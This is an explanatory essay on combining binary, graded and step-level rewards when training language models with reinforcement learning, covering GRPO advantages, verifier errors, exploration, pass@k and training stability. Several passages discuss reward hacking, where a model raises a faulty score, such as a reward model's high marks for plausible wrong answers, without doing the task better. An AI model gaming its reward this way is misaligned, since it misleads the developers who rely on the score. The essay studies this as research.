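# Mixing sparse and dense rewards in reinforcement learning for language models: the evidence on stability and exploration

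## Binary, graded and step-level rewards in language-model training

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its actions a score, called the reward, and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, chiefly to improve their mathematics, programming and use of tools. The usual reward for these tasks is binary: 1 if the model's answer passes a correctness check and 0 if it does not. A binary reward is easy to compute but carries little information. On a hard problem every attempt may score 0, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. Many developers therefore add a second signal, called a dense reward, that gives credit for partial success or for single steps of the reasoning. Published results disagree about how much this helps, partly because people use "dense" for quite different signals.

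### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next one at random according to those probabilities. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in standard reinforcement learning terms. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, the rule that picks actions, is the model itself. The reward is typically zero at every token except the last, when the whole response, or completion, receives its score.

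Because completions are sampled randomly, the same prompt yields different ones, and training depends on those differences. In each round, the training program takes a batch of prompts, samples several completions for each, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make better completions more likely and worse ones less likely. The next round samples from the updated model. The program does not have to show the model a correct solution. It reinforces completions the model has already produced, so training depends heavily on coverage, the probability that the current model assigns to correct solutions.

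Even academic work uses many samples. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 completions for each of 64 programming problems per round. Over 768 rounds, that comes to about 786,000 programs in a single run.

### From scores to updates

A raw score is a poor guide to how far the model should move. A 1 on a problem that the model always solves is no news, while a 1 on a problem that it solves once in fifty attempts is worth a great deal. The training program therefore works with an advantage: how much better or worse a completion did than some baseline. PPO, an older and still common algorithm, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops that network and compares each completion with the others sampled for the same prompt:

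A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A completion's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For four completions with rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25, so the deviations are 0.75 for the correct completion and −0.25 for each of the others. The average of their squares is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing the deviations by 0.433 gives an advantage of 1.73 for the correct completion and −0.58 for each incorrect one. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it averages the squares gets a standard deviation of 0.5, and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.) The four advantages add up to zero, so the incorrect completions' combined advantage is equal in size and opposite in sign to the correct completion's.

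Every token in a completion gets the same advantage. If a wrong solution contains nine sound lines and one error, the update penalizes all ten equally. Over many samples, the sound lines should also appear in correct solutions and regain probability, but this is slow and noisy, which is the main argument for scoring steps separately.

When rewards are binary and k of a prompt's G completions are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k)) / G. For each completion, there is a direction in which changing the model's parameters would make that completion more likely. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that GRPO's update for the prompt equals the average direction of the correct completions minus the average direction of the incorrect ones, multiplied by the standard deviation. The multiplier is therefore largest, at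 0.5, when the group is evenly split, and there is no update when every completion gets the same reward.

GRPO computes an advantage only by comparing a completion with others for the same prompt, so people often run it with far more samples per prompt than other methods use, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* took 64. A training program may also reuse one batch for several updates, after the first of which the model differs from the one that wrote the completions. GRPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Li and colleagues made only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1 and means clipping has no effect, so that differences between their runs come from the reward.

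The formula also works with graded rewards, which give the whole completion a single score that can fall between failure and success. Suppose the four completions score 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the advantages are 1.51, 0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Only the first completion is correct, but the second also has a positive advantage and becomes more likely. This teaches the model something a binary reward could not if the 0.6 means that the completion is most of the way to a solution, but it reinforces the wrong behavior if the score reflects tidy presentation or a shortcut that works only on easy cases.

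Step-level rewards, which are separate scores for parts of a completion, need a different calculation. *DeepSeekMath* normalises each step score by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group of completions and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later step. If a completion has three steps with normalised scores of 0.8, 0.5 and −1.2, tokens in the first step get an advantage of 0.1, those in the second −0.7 and those in the third −1.2. The last step is penalised most, but the first step gets almost no credit for its high score because the sum includes the scores of later steps.

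### Where the scores come from

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer, standardizes its form and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. An execution-based checker runs the response, for example by running a program against unit tests, which are small automatic checks that it gives the right output for a given input. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges the response against a reference. Training on signals of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

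Rule-based answer checkers typically err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected form, which is a false negative. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "180 minutes" where the reference answer is "3 hours", and of 90° against 0.5π in a geometry problem. Unit tests more often produce false positives, because they pass a faulty program if no test exercises the fault. A less obvious false positive occurs when a checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer meant to reward.

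A reward model is trained to give a completion a numerical score. It needs no reference answer when scoring, so it can handle questions whose answers no program can check. Developers often train one on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and the training pushes the score of the preferred response above the score of the other. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) observes that this objective fixes only the differences between scores. A score of 3 has no meaning on its own, and the objective sets no threshold between correct and incorrect answers. Other reward models train on responses labelled correct or incorrect and give something closer to a probability of correctness.

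Reward models misjudge plausible but wrong answers. They learn the features that good responses tended to have, and a fluent, well-organised solution with a mistake in the middle has most of them. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based checks seldom accept a wrong answer but reject many right ones, while reward models give smooth scores that are sometimes high for incorrect responses and low for correct ones. I think the reward models' errors are more dangerous in training, because the update makes high-scoring mistakes more frequent.

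 Raising the measured reward without doing the intended task any better is known as reward hacking.

A process reward model scores the steps of a completion one by one. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) formally defines one as a function that divides a completion into consecutive pieces and assigns a number to each. A model that scores whole completions is then the case with one piece. The definition does not specify where to divide the completion, which is difficult to decide because language models do not lay out their reasoning in uniform steps. It also does not specify what the number means, and Liu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct in itself, often from human labels. Others estimate the chance that a solution continuing from that step will end in the right answer, which developers can measure by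 letting a model finish the solution many times and counting the successes. These estimates can differ, since a line that restates the problem is correct but brings the solution no closer, while a line with a slip in it may still lead to the right answer if the model usually corrects the slip later.

### Two meanings of "dense"

A reward can be dense because it takes many values, or because it is given often within a completion. These properties are independent, and common reward signals combine them in different ways.

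| Signal | Values it can take | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer check | 0 or 1 | Once, at the end |
| Format bonus | Usually 0 or a small fixed amount | Once, at the end |
| Share of unit tests passed | 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1, for K tests | Once, at the end |
| Reward-model score | Any number on a continuous scale | Once, at the end |
| Process reward model | Right or wrong, or a continuous score | After every step |

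Tao and colleagues use "dense" for a reward model's continuous score, given once per completion. *PRPO* (2026) uses it for step-level scores and calls outcome rewards, which are given once at the end, sparse. Under that definition, Tao and colleagues' score would be sparse. A finding about one kind of signal is weak evidence about the other, because a graded reward for a whole completion can rank failed attempts but cannot locate their mistakes, while a process reward model can locate a mistake even if it only labels each step right or wrong.

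How finely the share of unit tests passed can grade programs depends on the number of tests. With one test, it is identical to the binary reward. With fifty, it can separate programs finely, provided that the tests do not all pass or fail together. The format bonus rewards a model for putting its answer in a required place or layout. It has only two values, like the exact-answer check, but it does not measure correctness. Adding a format bonus of 0.1 to a binary check produces a graded reward that can be 0, 0.1, 1 or 1.1.

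Rewards also differ in how often they are given. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes rewards given once per completion, once per step and once per token. Step-level rewards are denser than completion-level rewards but sparser than token-level ones, since a step may contain dozens of tokens that share one score.

### Entropy, pass@k and the KL penalty

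Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It is the negative sum of each token's probability times its natural logarithm. Two tokens with probability 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, and two with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. Researchers usually track the average over many positions in many completions. A low value means that repeated samples will look much alike, which leaves the training program little to compare. A high value does not guarantee useful variety, because a model can vary its wording while using the same failing method every time.

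Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled completions is correct. Li and colleagues estimate it in the standard way, by sampling n completions, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 correct completions out of 16, pass@1 is 0.125 and pass@4 is 0.45. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@k for large k is closer to a measure of which problems it can solve at all. Training can raise one without the other. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several samples but did not improve pass@k, which suggests that the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve.

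The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a fixed reference copy, commonly the model before this training began. At each token, the program estimates how far the two models' probabilities differ, multiplies the result by a coefficient and subtracts it from the quantity that training maximises. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04 and put the penalty directly into the training objective to avoid complicating the calculation of advantages. Other methods put it into the reward, where it becomes a token-level reward. Some recent work omits the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does so with a rule-based verifier, and Li and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor any control on entropy. The choice matters when comparing experiments because a penalty limits both how far a model can exploit a faulty score and how far it can move towards solutions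 that it seldom produced before.

### Ways to combine the signals

The simplest mixture is a weighted sum, r = c + λs, where c is the binary reward, s is the other score and λ is its weight. Yang and colleagues report that developers who must balance several objectives typically resort to fixed weighted sums. The range of s affects whether correct completions always score highest. If s is the share of tests passed and λ is 0.5, no failed program can outscore a fully correct one. A reward-model score may have no upper limit, in which case a wrong answer can outscore a right one. GRPO also stretches small differences when it divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 0.1, 0, 0, 0 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0.

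Alternatively, the check can bound the score. The program might score completions that fail the check between 0 and 0.1 and those that pass between 0.9 and 1, using the graded score only to set the position within each band. Every completion that passes then outranks every one that fails, but any correct answer the check wrongly rejects lands in the lower band.

A reward schedule changes the weights during training. It might start with a large λ, while correct answers are rare, and shrink it once the binary reward begins to vary within groups. Developers can also use the two rewards in separate stages, training a model on one and then training the finished model on the other, perhaps with different data or a different algorithm. The terminology is inconsistent. Li and colleagues call one of their designs a "two-stage" reward, but it changes the reward partway through a single run, so it is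 a schedule with one abrupt step.

These methods address different problems, and a developer may need more than one of them in the same project. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on training runs with one or a few GPUs, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, and a correctness gate later if the model learns to exploit a reward with several parts.

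## Exploration when correct answers are rare

Developers often add a dense reward to improve exploration, which can mean discovery or variety. Discovery means reaching solutions that the model almost never samples. Variety means keeping the model's attempts different as training continues, so that GRPO still has differences to compare. A model can produce varied attempts without ever solving a hard problem, and once it finds its first solution, it may repeat that solution in every attempt. Experiments on discovery count successes on problems that the starting model failed, while experiments on variety usually track entropy.

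### How often a binary reward gives no update

Suppose the model solves a prompt with probability p and the training program samples G completions independently. All G are correct with probability p^G and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. In both cases the group is uniform and the binary reward gives no update, so

P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the model samples G = 8 answers per prompt and each is correct with probability p, fewer than 1% of groups are uniform (all correct or all wrong) at p = 0.5. The share rises to 66% at p = 0.05 and 96% at p = 0.005, and the model learns nothing from these groups. The probability of a uniform group, p^G + (1 − p)^G, stays the same when p and 1 − p are swapped, so very easy prompts are as uninformative as very hard ones. This is why some developers select prompts of medium difficulty.

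An average success rate can hide the problem. If the model has a 5% chance of solving each prompt, a third of the groups give an update. If it solves a tenth of the prompts half the time and the rest never, the average is still 5%, but only about a tenth of the groups give an update, and none of them come from the prompts it never solves.

Larger groups help less than their size suggests. Raising G from 8 to 64 at p = 0.005 lifts the chance of a useful group from 4% to 27%, but it uses eight times as many completions. Eight groups of 8 would contain 0.31 useful groups on average, slightly more than the 0.27 expected from one group of 64. At p = 0.05 the difference is larger, with an average of 2.7 useful groups from the eight small groups and 0.96 from the large one.

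Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of count directly in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool works. After two failures with the key, switching tools is more likely to work. They controlled how often the pre-training data showed that switch, then trained the models with a binary reward. Before each run they computed the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win. Across 400 runs, the model had a 10% chance of learning to switch with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80. When the total number of attempts was fixed at 102,400, groups of 4 or 16 attempts led to success in 9 of 10 runs, and groups of 256 in 1 of 10.

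When the pre-training data showed the switch in only 1 of 232 decisions, no run learned it on the standard budget. Training made the switch even rarer because the key still won most games. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, so whether a solution is too rare to learn depends on how many groups the training budget allows. The figure of 35 is specific to an artificial game and models of at most 85 million parameters, but it should hold more generally that one failed run near the threshold is poor evidence that a reward cannot work.

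### Whether binary rewards only sharpen the model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training with a binary reward adds no new reasoning ability and only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, an effect researchers call sharpening. They compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt (pass@1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew into the tens or hundreds.

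In one of their own runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics for 450 steps of GRPO. On held-out problems, pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 in repeated sampling. A version trained by reinforcement learning solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23. The trained model solved 20, all but one of which the starting model had also solved.

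Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, since a mathematics checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, so guessing does not explain most of the problems the base model can solve.

The coverage argument gives a reason to expect sharpening. If the model gives a correct solution a probability of one in a billion, a run of a million completions will almost certainly never contain it, so the binary reward cannot reinforce it. Meanwhile, the common solutions gain probability at the expense of everything else.

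Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyze a simplified model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response. They prove that if the starting model gives that response with probability α, the number of reward checks needed for training grows roughly as 1/α. For prompts on which the model does little better than chance, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the response, so the number of checks can grow exponentially. A reward after every token avoids this exponential growth. For example, with ten options at each of 20 positions, a random guess at the whole sequence succeeds once in 10^20 attempts on average, but a learner that can check each token needs about ten tries per position, or 200 in all. The proof assumes that the step reward is always correct, whereas real process reward models make mistakes.

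Under the coverage argument, a model needs to sample some success with the underlying skill somewhere in the training set, but not on every problem, because updates on one problem also change its behavior on others. In one run, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' model never tried the alternative tool for one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching to that tool for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to try the other tool after the default fails.

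More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning rarely takes released models far beyond what their starting models could do. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with their starting models and split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing the answer within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems on which the starting model had finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. After subtracting the reverse cases, the last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. The 20 models came from only seven starting models, all of which could already reason at length, so they may have had less left to discover than a plain base model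 would.

These results do not prove that the base model lacks a solution or that training created it. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) points out that pass@k with a finite number of samples does not identify every path a model can generate. A solution with a probability of 0.001 has only a 23% chance of appearing in 256 samples. For a developer, it matters more in practice whether a dense reward can raise such a low probability when a binary reward cannot.

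### Clay and colleagues' test of dense rewards

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, addressed this question by controlling the starting probability of the target behavior. They used three versions of each model: the unmodified model, one fine-tuned on the behavior to make it more likely, and one trained against the behavior to make it less likely. They then ran reinforcement learning on each version with a binary and a dense reward.

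Their simpler task was to produce an exact 14-word film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. The sparse reward paid only if the quotation appeared, with a deduction for extra text that could at most halve the payment. The dense reward was a graded one based on edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target. It equals 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer string. Clay and colleagues measured success on 10,000 samples. The unmodified models gave these results:

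| Unmodified model | Before training | After sparse reward | After edit-distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | Above 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |

The graded reward made a large difference only for models in the middle of the range of starting success rates. Qwen2-7B learned from the sparse reward alone, after a plateau of about 40 steps. Qwen3-1.7B gained most from the graded reward. Clay and colleagues describe its sparse run as a complete failure, but its success rate in that run rose about twentyfold, from 0.48% to 10.0%. No model that started at 0.00% learned the quotation with either reward. Qwen3-8B probably received some signal, because edit distance varies between failed attempts. But among unrelated sentences, small differences in edit distance mostly reflect length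 and shared letters, which don't guide the model toward the quotation.

The version of Qwen3-1.7B with a raised starting probability of producing the quotation reached 98.7% exact matches with the sparse reward and fewer with the dense reward, which was based on edit distance. This is probably because the dense reward is almost as high for a near miss as for an exact match. The target has 68 characters and omits the apostrophe in "you're", so an output that restores the apostrophe fails the exact match but gets a dense reward of 0.986.

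The other task was a single problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks for the number of integer pairs (x, y) between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), which gives 51 pairs on one line and 67 on the other. Both lines pass through (0, 0), so the answer is 118 − 1 = 117. Clay and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter language model judge each completion against five milestones:

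- 0.05 for setting up the algebra
- 0.05 for the two relations between x and y
- 0.10 for applying the limits on x and y
- 0.15 for a correct count on one line
- 0.25 for subtracting the duplicate origin

A final answer of 117 earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.6. The reward also deducted 0.3 for circular reasoning and 0.5 for a missing answer box. Clay and colleagues call this a process reward model, but the training program receives one number per completion, which makes it a graded reward. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over 128 samples each:

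| Starting version | Before training | After binary reward | After graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised probability | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the middle row, the unmodified model went from 5 correct samples to 13 with the binary reward and to 118 with the graded one, a gap far too large to come from sampling noise. Clay and colleagues also read the graded run's output and found valid solutions that differed from the derivation they had used to train the raised version.

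They conclude, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that a dense and accurate reward can teach behavior that the base model has almost no chance of producing, but their numbers do not support so strong a conclusion. A model that solves a problem in 3.9% of attempts has a more than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Even the 0.48% rate on the quotation makes success nearly certain in 1,000 attempts. By Yue and colleagues' measure, both models could already do the task. The dense reward sharpened that ability much faster than the binary reward did, which is useful to a developer but does not show that the models discovered a new behavior.

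The comparison with the binary reward also relies on one number per condition, with no measure of variation across repeated runs. At a success rate of 3.9%, 27% of groups of 8 would contain at least one correct completion, so the reward signal was not extremely scarce. Qwen2-7B began the quotation task at a similar rate and reached 99.9% with the sparse reward. The binary run on the AIME problem might have improved sharply with more steps or a different random seed.

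The reward is the hardest part to reproduce. Someone who knew the solution wrote its milestones, weighted them so that later steps counted more, and added a separate score for the most tempting wrong answer. A developer with thousands of problems would have to generate such rubrics automatically, and no one could write them for problems without a known solution. Clay and colleagues trained and tested on the same problem, so the result doesn't show whether the model improved at related problems or learned only this one.

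Even the graded reward did not lead the suppressed version of the model to the correct answer. The model's average score rose to about 0.6, but its success rate stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. However, 0.6 is also the highest score possible without the correct answer, and a completion can earn it by answering 118. Under either explanation, only the correct answer could raise the score further, and fine-tuning had made that answer very unlikely, so the graded reward was by then as sparse as the binary one.

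### When no attempt succeeds

A model that produces no correct answers in a sample may still have a true success rate above zero, and the upper limit on that rate depends on the number of attempts. No successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and none in 10,000 with a rate of up to about 0.03%. Two experiments have tested dense rewards on models that produced no correct answers at the start of training, and they reached opposite results.

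In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten. They tried two methods with step-level rewards, VinePPO and Rewarding Progress, and a third that encourages varied answers. None produced any successes. All three worked on a much smaller graph, where the model's success rate was about 20% before training.

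The step-level rewards failed because these methods score a step by finishing the solution several times from before and after it and comparing the success rates. If no continuation succeeds, both rates are zero and so is the step's score. The dense reward then contains no more information than the binary one. Rewarding Progress can use a different model for the continuations, so Prakash and Buvanesh gave it models that solved 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. Between 50% and 60% of the step scores were then non-zero, but training still failed, often with the model repeating characters until it ran out of space. The researchers suspect that the helper models were too different from the model being trained, so a step from which a helper could recover was no use to that model.

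Changing the training data worked. When half the training set consisted of graphs with five branches of length five, the model learned to solve the large graphs from the binary reward alone. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches of length two, did not help, because the model could solve them without learning to search and backtrack. Mixing all the sizes also worked, so developers don't have to guess the right difficulty. The task is artificial and the researchers wrote their own versions of several methods, but the zero scores follow from the definition and would occur on any task.

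Unit tests allow partial rewards even when no program is fully correct, because a program can still pass some of the tests. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used such rewards on puzzles in which the model writes programs to sort robots by the colors on a tape. They invented the programming syntax, so it could not have appeared in the model's pre-training data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with a binary reward for passing every test made no progress. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave early gains that stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

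Sun and colleagues then took a model from the graded stage and continued training with the binary reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. A rate that low may be enough because they sampled 48 groups of 16 per step. By the group formula, between three and four of those groups would contain a success on average at p = 0.005. The graded reward only had to make the solution likely enough for the binary reward to work.

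This is better evidence of discovery than the AIME result because the starting model failed all 12,800 test attempts and the final model solved new puzzles of the same family. However, the puzzles share a strategy, so one discovery could apply to all of them, whereas ordinary programming problems are more varied. ExpRL, which uses dense rewards in a separate training stage, also reports gains in pass@k.

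The two results are compatible. A dense reward can help a model that has no successes only if failed attempts get different scores and the higher-scoring ones are closer to a solution the model can reach. In the graph task, scores from continuations did not differ between failed attempts, and with a stronger helper they differed in ways the model could not use. The share of tests passed met both conditions for long enough for the model to become able to produce full solutions.

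### Keeping attempts varied

Binary rewards tend to reduce variety even on problems the model can solve. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) attributes this to the objective. A model that always writes the same correct solution gets the same expected reward as one that spreads its probability over a hundred correct solutions, so the reward doesn't favor keeping the other 99. In theory, a very weak KL penalty would break the tie in favor of the base model restricted to its correct answers, which would preserve their relative frequencies. But a real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly, and Dymetman argues that weakening the penalty then pushes the network towards a handful of correct outputs. A small KL penalty also failed to protect coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without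 the penalty, and pass@128 was much lower.

A dense reward might counter this by distinguishing between attempts that receive the same binary reward. In the clearest comparison, from *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to analyze data by writing and running code. Their process reward model, DataPRM, can run its own code to check a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for a mistake that ruins the solution and 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can correct, such as a wrong file path that triggers an error message. The middle score is meant to avoid punishing trial and error. One run used only the outcome reward, while the other used an equal mixture of the outcome reward and the average step score.

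With the outcome reward alone, entropy fell to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward stopped rising. With the mixture, entropy stayed around 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Pass@3 rose only with the mixture. Qiu and colleagues conclude that finer rewards let the model explore more thoroughly.

That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. The training program averages the step scores into one number, so every token in a completion still gets the same advantage. The result is therefore evidence about a graded reward, not about crediting individual steps. Each group also contained only four completions. If each completion has a 0.75 probability of being correct, 32% of groups are all correct or all incorrect, and the average step score would still distinguish the completions within them. The benefit could come from the extra updates these groups provide, from the lenient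 treatment of correctable errors, or from more accurate scoring.

A higher pass@3 does not show that the solutions have become more varied either, because pass@3 rises whenever the model becomes more reliable. If the success rate on a problem goes from 0.5 to 0.6, pass@3 goes from 0.875 to 0.936 even if the variety of solutions stays the same. A test of variety would compare pass@k at a much larger k, or count the distinct methods among the correct solutions.

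Higher entropy alone is even weaker evidence. Clay and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 3, an open model, on 10,000 varied prompts with random rewards between 0 and 1. Entropy rose sharply at around step 400, just as the model's scores for mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed. When they used only 100 mathematics prompts, accuracy on grade-school mathematics dropped from 86% to about 32%, but entropy fell slightly. Step-level rewards can also raise entropy while accuracy falls.

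Restoring entropy after training does not recover the lost solutions either. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its token choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Training had probably removed some approaches entirely, and choosing tokens more randomly did not bring them back.

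## What training stability means and how mixing changes the update

A graded reward lets GRPO compare attempts at a problem even when they all fail. It may also make training less stable, but researchers use "stable" for four properties that don't always occur together: rewards that vary little, updates with little random noise, no sudden collapse, and accuracy that holds over a long run.

### Four meanings of stability

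The variance of the rewards, Var R, is the easiest aspect of stability to measure. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025), which compares reward schedules, defines stability as 1/(1 + Var R). A constant reward gets a perfect score of 1, but it makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing. The index can also fall as the model improves. With a binary reward and a success rate of p, the variance is p(1 − p), so the index drops from 1 to 0.8 as the model goes from solving none of its problems to solving half.

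The reward's units also affect the index. If the reward for a correct answer is 10 instead of 1, the index at p = 0.5 drops from 0.8 to 0.04, but GRPO's advantages stay the same because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 10. A graded reward with a narrow range will therefore score as more stable than a binary one, regardless of its effect on training. High variance does not guarantee a useful signal. A model that always solves half of its prompts and never solves the others has a reward variance of 0.25, the highest possible for a binary reward, but the rewards within each group are identical, so they give no signal.

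Gradient noise is the random part of an update. It arises because the training program estimates the best direction from a few sampled completions, and another sample would give a somewhat different estimate. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, measured one source of this noise in models that recommend films, books and music to Reddit users. The existing method scored each list of titles against the suggestions of one randomly chosen person who had answered the request. On the film data, the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance of the advantages. Within the 2,000-step training budget, this noise mainly slowed learning. When the researchers instead rewarded any title that at least one person had suggested, and sampled every request equally often, the models reached the old method's 2,000-step score in 25% to 53% of the steps.

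A collapse is a sudden loss of ability. In another run by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the KL divergence from the reference copy jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. *PRPO* describes a run trained only on step scores, in which the model ended up writing short, meaningless strings.

Accuracy can also decline slowly while the reward still looks good. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one binary reward for correctness and another for length. Under GRPO, the correctness reward started to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps, while the length reward stayed almost perfect. A 200-step experiment would have missed the decline. Reducing gradient noise does not always prevent such a decline, since some of Li, Jiang and colleagues' less noisy runs also peaked early and then got worse.

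### Why the weight cancels in a uniform group

Take the weighted sum of a binary reward c and a graded score s, with a small weight w:

r = c + ws

Suppose the graded score has a weight w of 0.01, and four completions have graded scores of 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. If only the first completion is correct, the rewards are 1.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0012. The advantages are 1.73 for the correct completion and −0.58 for each of the others. The last completion's higher graded score raises its advantage by only about 0.0005, so the graded term barely affects the update.

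Now suppose all four are wrong. The binary reward is the same for each of them, and subtracting the group mean removes it. What remains is the graded score's deviation from its own mean, multiplied by w. The standard deviation of the rewards is also w times that of the graded scores, so

A = w(s − mean of s) / (w × standard deviation of s) = (s − mean of s) / standard deviation of s

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The four rewards deviate from their mean by −0.00005, −0.00005, −0.00005 and 0.00015, and their standard deviation is 0.0000866, so the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. A difference of 0.02 in a score weighted at 1% therefore produces the same advantages as one correct answer in a group of four.

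The binary reward cancels in the same way when every completion is correct. *ViRA* (2026), which trains models to inspect large images, proves that if all N completions in a group are correct and only one receives an extra penalty, however small, that completion's advantage is −√(N − 1), or −3.32 for 12 completions. A wrong answer in a group that is half correct and half wrong has an advantage of −1, so training can discourage a correct answer with one unnecessary zoom more strongly than a wrong answer.

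The graded score's influence on training therefore depends mostly on the share of uniform groups, not on the value of w. When the model rarely succeeds, nearly all groups are uniform. If the graded scores within a uniform group differ at all, they alone determine its update, whether w is 0.5 or 0.001. When about half of the model's attempts succeed, few groups are uniform, and a small w does make the graded score unimportant. Once the model nearly always succeeds, most groups are uniform again, and the graded score mostly ranks correct answers against each other. Even with a fixed w, the graded score's influence falls and then rises as the model improves.

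### Extra signal and amplified noise

This cancellation makes a small graded term useful on hard prompts, because groups that would have produced no update now produce a full-sized one. If the completion that scored 0.12 is closer to a solution, the update moves the model strongly in the right direction long before its first success.

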